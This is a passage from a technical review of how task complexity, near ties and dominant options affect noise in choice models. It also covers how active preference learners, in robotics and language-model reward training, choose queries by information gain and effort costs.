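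None of these measures takes preferences into account, although a task with eight differing features is easy for someone who cares only about price. Swait and Adamowicz (1999), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, regard each of them as one component of complexity. They summarise the whole task with the entropy of its predicted choice shares,

H = −Σ qⱼ ln qⱼ,

where qⱼ is the share that the ordinary logit, with β = 1, predicts for option j. This is the entropy that active learners use, but with natural logarithms, so an even split between two options has an entropy of 0.69 instead of 1 bit. Entropy can be higher when there are more options.

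All of these measures are indirect. *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks* notes that researchers have simply assumed these measures reflect how difficult people find a choice. Its survey asked respondents to rate the difficulty of each choice.

### From entropy to the scale parameter

Swait and Adamowicz use the function

β = exp(θ₁H + θ₂H²).

The exponential keeps β positive, and the squared term allows β to fall and then rise, or rise and then fall, as entropy increases. A task with zero entropy has β = 1, which fixes the units of the weights.

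The estimates from a survey about renting apartments were θ₁ = −1.040 and θ₂ = 1.675. For a two-option task with a predicted 50/50 split, H = 0.69 and β = exp(−0.72 + 0.80) = 1.09. For an easy task with Δ = 3, H = 0.19 and β = exp(−0.20 + 0.06) = 0.87. By these estimates, people are less noisy in the balanced task. In a survey about orange juice, the estimates were θ₁ = −3.225 and θ₂ = 2.963, which imply that people are noisier in the balanced task.

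| Utility difference Δ | Predicted split | Entropy H | β, apartment values | β, orange juice values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50/50 | 0.69 | 1.09 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 73/27 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 88/12 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 95/5 | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 98/2 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

These figures are only illustrations, because tasks in the two surveys had three and four options. But they show how much the choice of θ matters for near ties. Since information is proportional to β², a near tie provides 18 per cent more information than at β = 1 with the apartment values, and 80 per cent less with the orange juice values.

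With two options, the entropy depends only on the size of Δ. Making β a function of entropy therefore only bends the S-shaped curve that relates Δ to choices, so a better fit could mean either that complexity affects the noise or that the noise is not logistic. Tasks with three or more options can help separate these explanations, because a third option can change the entropy without changing the utility difference between the other two. Measures such as the number of features can also help, because they can vary while Δ stays the same.

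### U shape or steady decline

Danthurebandara and colleagues mention a 2009 model by Zsolt Sándor and Philip Hans Franses in which people become steadily less consistent as tasks get more complex. Swait and Adamowicz instead expected β to follow a U shape. In easy tasks, even someone who makes little effort can find the best option. In moderately complex tasks, some people make enough effort and others don't, so their answers vary more. Swait and Adamowicz argue that in the most complex tasks, the options are so similar in utility that the noise decreases again.

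The last step is the least convincing. Similar utilities make choices hard to predict at any β, but that doesn't mean people judge the options more precisely. The argument works best when the options themselves are similar, since two nearly identical buses offer few differences to misjudge, and less well when a slow, cheap bus and a fast, expensive one are equally good.

Swait and Adamowicz tested their model on ten data sets, four of real choices and six from surveys. Complexity had a statistically significant effect in eight. In four of these, β was lowest at intermediate entropy, as they had predicted. In the other four, β rose across the whole range of entropy, perhaps because the data had too few easy tasks to show the initial fall. It is surprising that β did not decline steadily in any of the eight, given that Louviere and colleagues found people less consistent with more efficient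 designs, and that β in the British health survey was lowest for the design with the most near ties.

The result may depend on how researchers calculate entropy. In an earlier paper, *The Effect of Choice Environment and Task Demands on Consumer Behavior* (1996), Swait and Adamowicz gave every feature the same weight when they predicted the choice shares. They expected people to try harder as tasks became more complex, then eventually give up or take shortcuts, so β should rise and then fall. It did so when they pooled six surveys, peaking at an entropy of about 1.0, where it was about 15 per cent higher than at zero.

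One of those surveys, about where to hunt moose, appears in both papers. In the first, β peaks at an entropy of about 0.6. In the second, which predicts the shares from the estimated weights, β rises throughout the range. The second version fits the answers better with fewer extra parameters, and equal weights are a poor guide to which options people find close. But when the same weights determine both utility and entropy, the curve for β can also compensate for mistakes in the utility formula. Because the same answers support two conflicting curves, neither is a safe basis for predicting how people will handle near ties.

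The 1996 paper also let β depend on the total entropy of the tasks a person had already completed. People choosing orange juice seemed to become more consistent over 16 tasks. In a survey about caribou conservation, consistency seemed to peak after one or two tasks and then decline, but the model as a whole did not fit significantly better than one with a constant β.

Differences in preferences could also explain all these curves, because the models assume that everyone has the same weights. People with different weights disagree about trade-offs but agree when one option is better in every respect, so choices that involve trade-offs will look noisier even if nobody makes a mistake. Conversely, differences in noise can be mistaken for differences in preferences. In *Difficult Choices*, Marsh and Phillips (2012) asked New Zealanders about water quality in a local river. When they let β vary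 with observable factors such as time spent on a task, the estimated differences between people's preferences shrank. People who took longer answered more consistently, but only up to a point.

### What a constant β does to the weights

Swait and Adamowicz warn that ignoring complexity biases the estimated weights. They cite a general 1984 result that uneven noise distorts the estimates in models such as the logit, whereas in linear regression it only makes them less precise. The bias is worse when the noise depends on the same features as the utility, as it does here. Swait and Adamowicz did not measure the bias against known weights.

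For example, suppose that speed and price both have a weight of 1. A survey measures the weight on speed with pairs that differ by one unit of speed, and the weight on price with pairs that differ by three units of price. With the orange juice values, β is 0.42 for the speed pairs and 0.60 for the price pairs. A logit with a constant β would give estimated weights of 0.42 and 0.60, so price would seem 44 per cent more important than speed, although the difference comes from noise and not preference. If both features appeared equally often in easy and hard tasks, the bias would mostly affect the overall size of the weights.

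Forecasts that hold β constant can also be wrong. If the fare rises on the better of two buses, that bus becomes less attractive, but the choice also becomes closer, which changes β. The forecast includes only the first effect.

### Choosing tasks when the noise varies

If β depends on the task, a designer should account for this when choosing tasks. Danthurebandara and colleagues did so with semi-Bayesian designs. A semi-Bayesian design minimises the average D-error over a range of plausible weights, whereas an ordinary D-efficient design relies on a single guess at them. It is called semi-Bayesian because researchers use a prior over the weights to choose the tasks but not to analyse the answers.

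Danthurebandara and colleagues averaged the D-error over 2,000 random draws of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂. Their computer search started with random tasks, changed one feature level at a time and kept every change that reduced this average. They repeated the search from 1,500 starting points to avoid settling for a poor design. For comparison, they built designs the same way but with a constant β.

In the main simulation, 100 respondents each answered 15 pairs, with four features at three levels each. The average values of θ₁ and θ₂ were either −1 and 1.7 or −2 and 3, close to the estimates for apartments and moose hunting. The researchers drew 120 sets of true values, simulated the answers and measured how far the estimates were from the truth. Taking complexity into account reduced the typical error by 20 to 26 per cent. In a smaller design, with six tasks of three options, it reduced the error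 by 30 to 36 per cent overall and by 35 to 40 per cent for the weights alone. A researcher would need about 2.4 times as many respondents to reduce the error by 35 per cent through recruitment alone.

These gains are probably close to the best case, because the simulated respondents followed the entropy model exactly and their values of θ came from the distribution the designers had used. In practice, designers would have to choose between conflicting published estimates of whether people are more or less consistent on near ties.

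Danthurebandara and colleagues tested one kind of mistake by comparing a design for the full function with a design for a simpler one without the squared term. When the squared term was small or absent, using the full version reduced accuracy by about 16 per cent. When it was large, using the simpler version reduced accuracy more, so they recommend always including the squared term. However, they also analysed the answers to the simpler design with the simpler model, so part of the larger loss comes from the analysis rather than the choice of tasks. They also assumed that entropy is the right measure of complexity.

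### Options that are better in every respect

Very easy tasks can cause problems as well. An option is dominant if it is at least as good as every alternative on every feature, like a bus that is both faster and cheaper. In *Detecting dominance in stated choice data*, Bliemer, Rose and Chorus (2017) show that with two options, two features and three levels per feature, 78 per cent of all possible tasks have a dominant option. With four features, the figure is still 38 per cent.

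The ordinary logit predicts too many errors when one option is dominant. Bliemer and colleagues assumed utility weights of −0.2 per minute and −1.2 per dollar, and later surveyed 360 people about pairs of driving routes. For two 15-minute routes, one costing $3 and the other $2, the utility difference Δ is 1.2 and the logit predicts that 23 per cent of people will choose the more expensive one. Only 1 per cent did. For a 10-minute route costing $4 and a 20-minute route costing $1, Δ is larger, at 1.6, but 21 per cent chose the faster route, which has the lower utility under these weights. Many of them probably valued their time more highly than these weights imply. Such differences don't affect which option is better when one is dominant, and the comparison is also easier.

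#### Detecting dominance

Bliemer and colleagues detect dominant options by calculating regret, which adds up the ways in which an option is worse than its rivals. For two options, with wₖ and xₖ the weight and difference for feature k, the regrets are

R(A) = Σ max(0, −wₖxₖ) and R(B) = Σ max(0, wₖxₖ).

If the smaller regret is zero, the task offers no trade-off. To check this, a designer only needs to know whether people prefer more or less of each feature, not how strongly.

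The utility difference Δ equals R(B) − R(A), so two pairs can have similar utility differences but very different regrets. Suppose route A takes 10 minutes and route B takes 11, and both cost $1. The regrets are 0 and 0.2. If A instead takes 25 minutes and costs $1, while B takes 10 minutes and costs $4, the regrets are 3.0 and 3.6. The first pair has the higher entropy, 0.69 compared with 0.65, so entropy rates it as slightly harder, even though its answer is obvious and the second pair requires a real trade-off between time and cost.

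A near tie can be easy if one option is dominant, but only if people can perceive the difference. In the line experiment, the longer line was always dominant, yet people barely did better than chance when the lines differed in length by one pixel.

#### The effect on the estimates

To measure the distortion, Bliemer and colleagues simulated 2,500 people who always chose a dominant option when there was one and otherwise followed the ordinary logit. The table shows the estimates from fitting a logit with a constant β to their answers to several designs.

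| Design | Tasks with a dominant option | Weight per minute | Weight per dollar | Value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | | −0.200 | −1.200 | $10.00 |
| Random | 72% | −0.396 | −2.240 | $10.60 |
| D-efficient | 25% | −0.247 | −1.461 | $10.15 |
| D-efficient, no dominant options | 0% | −0.197 | −1.185 | $9.98 |

Because the simulated people made no errors in the easy tasks, the logit overestimated the strength of their preferences. With the random design, the estimated weights were nearly twice their true size, but the estimated value of an hour, which depends on their ratio, was only 6 per cent too high. The distortion therefore matters mainly for forecasts.

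The D-efficient design with dominant options also looked better in advance. Its D-error was 11 per cent lower than that of the design without them, because the calculation assumed that people would make informative errors that they rarely make.

#### Correcting the scale or removing the tasks

Bliemer and colleagues propose a correction that makes β depend on regret:

β = M^(−γ),

where M is the smallest regret in the task divided by the average regret. M is close to 1 when the options have similar regrets and close to 0 when one option is dominant, so a positive γ gives dominant options a high β. In practice, they use a smoothed version of M that never reaches zero, since β would otherwise be infinite.

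In the survey, the estimate of γ was only 0.055, because people chose the worse option in about 3 per cent of the tasks that had a dominant option. When Bliemer and colleagues removed the 51 people who had done so at least once, the estimate rose to 0.540, which made β between 11 and 27 in those tasks. But removing these people left no errors in those tasks, so a very high β was inevitable and is little evidence of how reliably people answer easy questions.

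The correction improved the fit but did not make the estimates from different designs agree. Across four designs, the estimated value of an hour ranged from $7.33 to $10.17 with a constant β and from $7.33 to $11.12 with the correction. Some of this variation could be due to chance or to differences between the respondents.

It seems safer to leave these tasks out at the design stage, as Bliemer and colleagues recommend. Their software keeps only tasks in which every option has some regret, then searches for the most D-efficient combination. For completed surveys, they recommend keeping the answers and applying the correction, because errors in easy tasks can still contain information. In one of their four designs, every task had a dominant option, and the logit could estimate the weights only because people had made about 22 errors in 1,440 answers. If those errors were lapses, the estimates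 reflect how often people were careless rather than how they trade time against money.

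## Selection rules that count the person's uncertainty

Survey designers can remove unhelpful tasks before anyone sees them, but an active learner has to score its candidate queries again after every answer. Unpredictability alone is a poor score, because some of it is only noise in the person's answers. Bıyık and colleagues deal with this by subtracting the part of the uncertainty that comes from the person:

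information gain = H(answer) − E_w[H(answer | w)].

H(answer) is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will choose. H(answer | w) is the uncertainty that would remain given the weights w, and E_w averages it over the learner's current beliefs about w. Under the logistic formula, this remaining uncertainty comes from noise in the person's answers, so it measures how hard the query is for them. A query scores well if the answer is hard to predict from the learner's current beliefs but would be easy to predict given the person's preferences.

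### Three pairs with the same prediction

Suppose β = 1 and the robot considers ideal speeds of 4 and 6 m/s equally likely. It compares three pairs of speeds centred on 5 m/s.

| Speeds in m/s | Person picks the speed nearer their ideal | Learner's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | (tie) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| About 4.88 and 5.12 | 62% | 1 bit | 0.96 bits | 0.04 bits |
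| About 4.26 and 5.74 | 95% | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

The robot predicts a 50/50 split for all three pairs, because the two possible ideals favor opposite options equally strongly. But the answer to the widest pair is worth about 17 times as much as the answer to the middle one, and the answer to the identical pair is worth nothing.

The formula always gives the expected fall in the entropy of the learner's beliefs. After an answer to the widest pair, the robot is 95 per cent sure of one ideal, so the entropy of its beliefs falls from 1 bit to 0.29. Calculating the expected fall from the answers is usually easier than calculating it from the weights, since a query has two possible answers but there are infinitely many possible weights. Bıyık and colleagues draw a sample of weights from the learner's beliefs and calculate the probability of each answer under every set of weights in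 the sample. The expected fall is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions.

The formula is much older than its use in robotics. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) traces the idea to Dennis Lindley's 1956 work on experimental design and David MacKay's 1992 work on data selection. Machine learning researchers often call it Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, because the gain is highest when plausible sets of weights make confident but conflicting predictions.

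### Why volume removal favors identical options

When Bıyık and colleagues wrote their paper, a popular alternative in robotics was volume removal. An answer multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the chance that those weights gave to the answer. Before the learner rescales the results to add up to 1, their total has fallen, and volume removal selects the query with the largest expected fall. If the learner predicts that the person will choose option k with probability pₖ, that choice removes a share of 1 − pₖ. The expected fall is therefore

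Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ) = 1 − Σ pₖ².

This depends only on the learner's prediction, so all three pairs of speeds get the same score of one half.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that a query with identical options gets the highest possible score. With K options, the probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is at least 1/K and no query can score more than 1 − 1/K. If all the options are the same, the person picks each with probability 1/K whatever their weights, so the query reaches this maximum even though the robot learns nothing from the answer. With two identical options, for example, either answer halves the probability of every set of weights, and rescaling restores the robot's original beliefs.

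Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier studies. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the score has many local peaks, and a computer search often stops at one of them instead of finding a pair of identical movements. At some of these peaks, the prediction is 50/50 because plausible weights disagree, which makes the query informative. A more thorough search could therefore have made the method's queries worse.

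### Easy queries first, harder ones later

Information gain does not favor easy queries in every situation. Once the learner's beliefs are narrow, all plausible weights imply nearly the same utility difference, and

information gain ≈ β² · p(1 − p) · Var(Δ) / (2 ln 2) bits,

where Var(Δ) is the variance of the utility difference under the learner's beliefs. The factor β²p(1 − p) is the Fisher information about Δ, which is highest at a tie. The best query is then often a near tie between options that differ enough for Δ to remain uncertain.

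For example, once the robot has narrowed the ideal speed to between 5.9 and 6.1 m/s, comparing 2 with 10 m/s yields about 0.13 bits of information, even though the person will choose the wrong option almost a third of the time. Hardly any other query would be more informative. To spare the person such queries, a designer has to add an explicit penalty for effort or have the robot stop asking.

### Choosing one query at a time

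*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) shows that this rule is optimal for a single answer but not, in general, over several rounds.

Bıyık and colleagues (2019) stated that a robot choosing queries one at a time would come close to the best possible sequence if it could ask somewhat more queries. Their argument relied on diminishing returns, meaning that a query is worth less once the robot has heard the answers to others.

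Bıyık, Losey and colleagues withdrew that guarantee in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020). Returns diminish on average, but they can increase after a particular answer. Suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that the ideal speed is 6 m/s rather than 4 m/s. If the person answers a pair correctly 95 per cent of the time, one answer is expected to provide 0.30 bits of information. If that answer unexpectedly points to 4 m/s, the robot's belief in 6 m/s drops to 32 per cent, and a second, independent answer to the same pair is expected to provide 0.64 bits.

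### Tests with simulated users and people

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: controlling a simple mathematical system, driving a car, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past obstacles with a Fetch robot's arm. For each task, they generated 100 users with random weights and measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones in direction.

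The robot learned faster with information gain than with volume removal on all four tasks. The simulated users also made fewer errors, especially in the early queries, when the robot's beliefs were still broad. However, they made only slightly fewer errors than with randomly chosen queries, so much of the improvement in ease came from avoiding the near ties that volume removal selects.

The researchers then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 queries, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one. After every query, they rated on a seven-point scale how easy it was to choose, and said whether they could tell the options apart.

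People found the information-gain queries easier in all three tasks. They also reported fewer indistinguishable pairs, though the difference was statistically significant only for driving and tossing. After those two tasks, they watched one movement based on the weights each method learned, and tended to prefer the one from information gain.

The simulations were ideal for information gain because the simulated users followed the same noise model that the robot used to calculate their uncertainty. If real people are noisier than the assumed β implies, the robot will overestimate what it can learn from them. The human studies were small and did not include random queries, so they cannot show whether information gain produces easier queries than random selection does. The researchers also did not repeat queries to check whether people answered more consistently, and ease ratings are only indirect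 evidence of that.

### What else makes a query easy

Later studies suggest that ease also depends on the options available to the learner. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to rate the same statement about ease. Queries selected by information gain from randomly generated robot movements received a median rating of 4.5 out of 7. CRED also uses information gain, but it first samples several plausible sets of weights and plans the best movement for each. It then rearranges the scene, for example by moving objects on a table, to bring out the differences between them. Its queries received a median rating of 6.0.

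Each option in a CRED query is one that a person with plausible preferences might want, while the random movements did not even have to reach the goal. Simulated users read the features directly, so they had no trouble with the random movements and could not reveal that a movement is hard to interpret. On a delivery task, the random movements were the only alternative that CRED did not outperform in simulation. When people answered, however, the correlation between the learned and the intended rewards was 0.57 with random movements and 0.78 with CRED. The experimenters knew the intended reward because they had told participants what to prefer.

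People may also struggle to watch several features at once. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied a robot that carries a mug of coffee and has already seen demonstrations that neglected one feature, such as the distance to a laptop. Twelve people answered information-gain queries under four conditions. Correcting the robot's initial beliefs about the neglected feature made the learned reward more accurate but had no detectable effect on workload. Telling people which feature to focus on improved the learned reward, reduced workload and made the queries easier to answer.

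The standard formula doesn't account for this kind of difficulty because it assumes the person considers every feature. But focusing on one feature has drawbacks. In Merker and colleagues' simulations, people who attended only to the neglected feature gave no information about how to balance it against the others, and in some cases the learned reward got worse as the queries continued.

### Information gain in language models

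*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses information gain to choose questions for a language model to ask. Its example is a game in which the model has to guess a famous person. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, of which only 0.17 would remain if the model knew who the person was, so the gain is 0.80 bits. For a question about whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal, the figures are 0.89 and 0.88, so the gain is only 0.01.

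In this example, the remaining uncertainty has little to do with how hard the question is to answer. The model may be unable to predict which kind of metal Hugh Laurie prefers, but he might be able to answer immediately. The same problem can arise with a robot if its list of features omits something that matters to the user. H(answer | w) then reflects the learner's lack of information as well as the person's hesitation.

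On average, BED-LLM won the guessing game 37.4 percentage points more often than a model that simply generated its own questions. The comparison does not measure how much of this improvement came from subtracting the remaining uncertainty.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) instead uses the person's uncertainty as a cut-off. It trains a chatbot using several reward models, and discards a pair of answers if the average entropy of the models' predictions exceeds 0.6. It calculates entropy with natural logarithms, so with a single model this cut-off would discard any pair with a predicted split closer to even than about 71/29.

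A cut-off can also remove useful queries. For example, the comparison of 2 with 10 m/s, which was about the best query left for the robot, has an average entropy of just over 0.6. With the same number of labels, AERO produced better chatbots than three other methods in tests on two small language models. But AERO also selects which prompts get an outside label, so the cut-off may not explain the improvement. The experiments also used a reward model as the judge instead of people.

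### Comparisons with random selection

*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) calls information gain standard for preference learning. It may not save many queries in practice, because the learner has to estimate both kinds of uncertainty.

Two studies of classification, where the learner selects examples and receives their correct labels, show why the uncertainty estimates matter. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) used images whose exact uncertainties were known. Selecting images by the learner's own uncertainty required 47.8 per cent fewer labels than selecting them by total entropy. In *probly* (2026), the learners had to estimate their uncertainty from tables of data, and most methods failed to beat random selection. None beat margin sampling, a simple rule that picks examples whose two most likely labels are almost equally probable.

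Random selection can also be a strong competitor when people or models compare chatbot answers. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found it hard to beat with a rule that selects for the chatbot's uncertainty and then filters pairs by the predicted difference in reward. However, this rule is not the same as information gain.

Zhou and Biyik provide a more direct test. They learn rewards with neural networks, which have so many parameters that representing uncertainty about them takes a lot of computation. Their method, PreferenceEKF, tracks uncertainty along only 200 directions in parameter space and updates it after each answer. It can then sample 100 plausible networks with little computation and use them to calculate information gain.

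PreferenceEKF and four other ways of representing uncertainty were tested on 12 simulated control tasks. The learners asked 60 queries, and roughly 5 to 15 per cent of the simulated answers were wrong. Of the three acquisition functions, information gain performed best overall and disagreement between the sampled networks came second. The entropy of the predicted answer came last, as one would expect if ignoring noise in the person's answers hurts learning.

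The advantage over random queries was less consistent. The table shows how much information gain improved each learner's predictions of new answers, averaged over the course of learning. The scores are on a log-likelihood scale, and positive numbers favor information gain.

| Way of representing uncertainty | Improvement over random queries | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Several separately trained networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
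| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling the last layer's parameters | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Randomly switching off parts of a network | −0.02 | 0.825 |

PreferenceEKF was among the best learners overall, but it gained almost nothing from choosing its queries. It already learned quickly from random ones, which left less room for improvement. When Zhou and Biyik used the learned rewards to train control policies, the policies performed about equally well whichever method had produced the reward, even though some methods had made better predictions.

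Zhou and Biyik also replaced the simulated answers with labels from crowdsourced workers. None of the five learners then did better with information gain than with random queries, and none predicted the human answers well. They suggest that the workers had different preferences, whereas their method assumes a single set. Individual workers' errors may also not have followed the assumed noise model, which would make the estimates of their uncertainty wrong. It is hard to tell these explanations apart using labels from many people. Repeating the experiment with one person at a time would remove the differences in preferences and leave only the errors.

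## Adding a cost for effort and making questions easier

Information gain counts a query as difficult only if the person is likely to answer it inconsistently. It does not account for how long the answer takes or how tiring or irritating the question is. A comparison that takes five seconds can get the same score as one that requires watching two long videos of a robot arm. A designer can change the score so that the learner avoids demanding queries, or keep the informative query and help the person answer it.

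### Subtracting a cost or dividing by time

Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from the information gain:

score = information gain − c(query).

The cost can reflect the time an answer takes, how many similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard the options are to interpret. Another approach is to divide the information gain by the expected response time, which gives a rate in bits per second.

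Suppose the household robot can ask about speed by showing two full recordings, two short clips or two diagrams. The gains and times below are invented, and each second subtracts 0.01 bits from a question's gain.

| Query | Gain in bits | Time | Gain minus cost | Gain per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 0.60 | 30 s | 0.30 | 0.020 |
| Clips | 0.45 | 12 s | 0.33 | 0.038 |
| Diagrams | 0.20 | 4 s | 0.16 | 0.050 |

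The recordings rank first on gain alone, followed by the clips and then the diagrams. Subtracting the cost puts the clips first, and dividing by time puts the diagrams first and the recordings last.

To subtract a cost, the designer has to decide how many bits a second of the person's time is worth. In this example, the recordings are best if a second is worth less than about 0.008 bits, the clips are best from there up to about 0.031, and the diagrams are best from there up to 0.05. Above 0.05, no query is worth asking. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) describes a method for a robot that can ask about preferences or request a demonstration. The method needs a scale factor to make costs comparable with information gain.

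Subtracting the cost also gives a stopping rule, under which the robot stops asking once even the best query has a negative score. Bıyık and colleagues offer a proof that this rule is optimal, but the proof relies on the same assumption of diminishing returns as the guarantee they later withdrew. Suppose each query costs 0.32 bits for the earlier robot, which is 90 per cent sure the ideal speed is 6 m/s. The next answer is worth 0.30 bits, so under the rule the robot stops. But 14 per cent of the time that answer would point to 4 m/s, and a second answer would then be worth 0.64 bits. Asking once, and again only if the first answer points to 4 m/s, has an expected net value of about 0.02 bits, compared with zero for stopping.

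Dividing the expected gain by time avoids having to decide how much information a second is worth, but the learner has to predict each query's full duration. If loading adds ten seconds to each of the three queries, the clips have the highest rate and the diagrams the lowest. The designer may also need to predict whether the person will answer. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) take this into account when choosing the format of a question. If people responded to the recordings only half of the time, the expected gain from that query would fall from 0.60 to 0.30 bits.

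*Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization for Prototyping Interactive Devices* (2026) defends a similar ratio, expected improvement per unit of cost, as a rate of return. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best design or setting when each trial has a high cost. However, *Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Evaluation Costs* (2021) proves that maximising this ratio can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best strategy. In its example, the search uses its first two trials on low-cost settings that are unlikely to be the best. Ignoring cost can fail just as badly, and *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) constructs problems on which each approach performs poorly.

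These results are about searching for a maximum, so they do not directly apply to learning weights. But a preference learner could make a similar mistake by asking many quick questions about a feature that hardly affects what the robot should do.

### Pairs that differ mainly in one feature

People may find it easier to compare two movements if only one thing about them differs. Bıyık and colleagues propose an interpretability cost that favors such pairs. With x for the feature differences, it is

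c(query) = ε − (largest |xₖ| − second-largest |xₖ|).

If two movements differ by 2.0 in speed and 0.3 in distance from an obstacle, the cost is ε − 1.7. If the difference in distance is 1.8 instead, the cost rises to ε − 0.2. The constant ε does not affect which query scores best, but a higher value makes the robot stop asking questions sooner.

This cost does not depend on the weights, so the robot can calculate it before it has learned anything. However, the cost can outweigh the information gain entirely unless the designer scales it down. An answer to a two-way query provides at most 1 bit, while the gap between the two feature differences in the first pair is 1.7. The features are scaled to have a variance of 1 under random movements, so gaps this large should not be rare among 500,000 candidate queries.

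The robot may then choose questions that teach it nothing because it already knows the answer, such as a choice between two bus services that differ only in price. Even when it does not know the answer, a question that varies only one feature mostly shows whether the person wants more or less of that feature. To learn how much of one feature the person would give up for another, the robot needs to ask about a trade-off between them.

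Bıyık and colleagues tested this cost only in simulation. They used 100 simulated users to find a value of ε that stopped the questions roughly when learning levelled off, then tested that value on 100 others. The robot stopped close to the point that maximised its total score. This shows that a value of ε chosen with some simulated users also works for similar ones, but not that real people find the questions easier.

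### Avoiding difficult pairs

A simpler change is to give the person's uncertainty more weight:

score = H(answer) − λ · E_w[H(answer | w)].

With λ = 1, the score equals information gain. Bıyık and colleagues suggest adding such a weight when questions need to be easier, but leave it to further research. Once the robot has narrowed the ideal speed to between 5.9 and 6.1 m/s, the answer to a comparison of 2 and 10 m/s has a total uncertainty of 1 bit, of which about 0.87 comes from the person. Any λ above about 1.15 makes this question's score negative, so the robot would prefer a question with a completely predictable answer, which scores zero.

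A designer can also exclude pairs whose options differ by less than a set minimum. If the difference is in utility, the learner has to estimate it from the weights it is still learning. *SENIOR* (2025) instead favors pairs of robot movements that look clearly different. A visible difference is easier to check, but people may still find two very different movements equally good.

#### Learning which pairs people can compare

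*S-EPOA* (2024) reports that people's choices between robot movements matched the true ranking less often as the difference in performance shrank, and warns that selecting "informative" queries can make the problem worse. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found such an effect with a simulated teacher that skipped near ties. On four tasks, OPRL, which selects pairs on which several reward models disagree, produced clear comparisons 13 to 32 per cent of the time, compared with 36 to 50 per cent for a simpler baseline. Yet OPRL led to better robot behavior than the baseline on all nine tasks in the main comparison, so a learner can ask harder questions and still learn more. Some of that advantage may come from using several reward models.

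CLARIFY uses earlier answers, including skipped queries, to learn a map that places movements far from each other when people can easily tell them apart. It favors distances at which clear pairs outnumber unclear ones, then picks the remaining pairs with the most disagreement. Mu and colleagues compared it with OPRL by asking people to judge a simulated walking robot, with 100 labels in each of three runs.

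| Measure | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Queries people could answer | 63% | 53% |
| Answers matching the true ranking | 87% | 67% |
| Score of the trained robot | 421 | 266 |

With only three runs, the difference in how many queries people could answer may be due to chance, but the difference in accuracy is larger.

Always choosing the clearest pairs worked worse. With the simulated teacher, the success rate fell from 78 to 61 per cent when the task was to turn a dial, and from 68 to 49 per cent when it was to sweep an object into a hole. Mu and colleagues think the clearest queries were too similar to one another. A minimum difference can therefore be a useful filter, but maximising the difference is a poor way to choose queries.

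#### Asking a language model to screen queries

*MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2024) uses a language model to go down a ranked list of queries and pick the first that it predicts the person can answer, based on what they have said about earlier ones. In a test on choosing driving routes, simulated users could answer 64 per cent of all queries but only 43 per cent of the top-ranked ones. Screening raised the second figure to 58 per cent, still below the share for all queries.

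Screening helps only if the model approves answerable queries more often than unanswerable ones. Mistral-7B, a small model, approved 65 per cent of answerable queries and 70 per cent of unanswerable ones, so screening with it was worse than not screening. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was used in the main test, approved 72 per cent of answerable queries and 38 per cent of unanswerable ones.

The ranking rule probably created much of the problem. It calculates the probability of the less likely answer under each plausible set of weights, then scores the query by the average. This score is highest when the person would be undecided whatever their preferences. Information gain penalises those queries, so using it might have left the language model less to correct.

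#### When options are too far apart

Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, change the noise model instead of adding a penalty. They assume people also struggle with options that are too different, because these lack common ground for comparison. In their model, the noise in judging an option grows with its squared distance from the person's ideal. If D_A and D_B are the squared distances of the two options, then

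P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(D_B − D_A) / (σ₀ √(D_A² + D_B²)))),

where σ₀ sets the amount of noise. The learner then uses ordinary information gain, which favors a moderate distance between the options.

The choice of model matters a great deal. Suppose the person's ideal is 6.2 m/s. The usual formula with β = 1 predicts that they will correctly choose 10 over 2 m/s 96 per cent of the time, but 6.2 over 5.8 m/s only 54 per cent of the time. With σ₀ = 0.5, the new model predicts 57 and 88 per cent respectively. The 88 per cent figure is implausible if nobody can see the difference between 5.8 and 6.2 m/s. In the line-length experiment, accuracy kept rising as the gap widened, but lines differ in only one respect, so the experiment is not a good test of whether options with less in common are harder to compare.

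### Choosing the question format by bits per second

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues apply the gain-per-second rule to the format of a question. They try to learn which words a person considers positive. The usual approach asks the person to label one word at a time as positive or negative. They compare this with the picking and ranking tasks from their response-time experiment, except that the person sometimes picks the most negative word instead of the most positive.

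#### The response model

Each word has a list of features z, which are 300 numbers from an existing language model plus a constant. The person's score for a word is a weighted sum of these features plus Gumbel noise, so the probability of picking word i as the most positive is

P(pick i) = exp(β w·zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β w·zⱼ).

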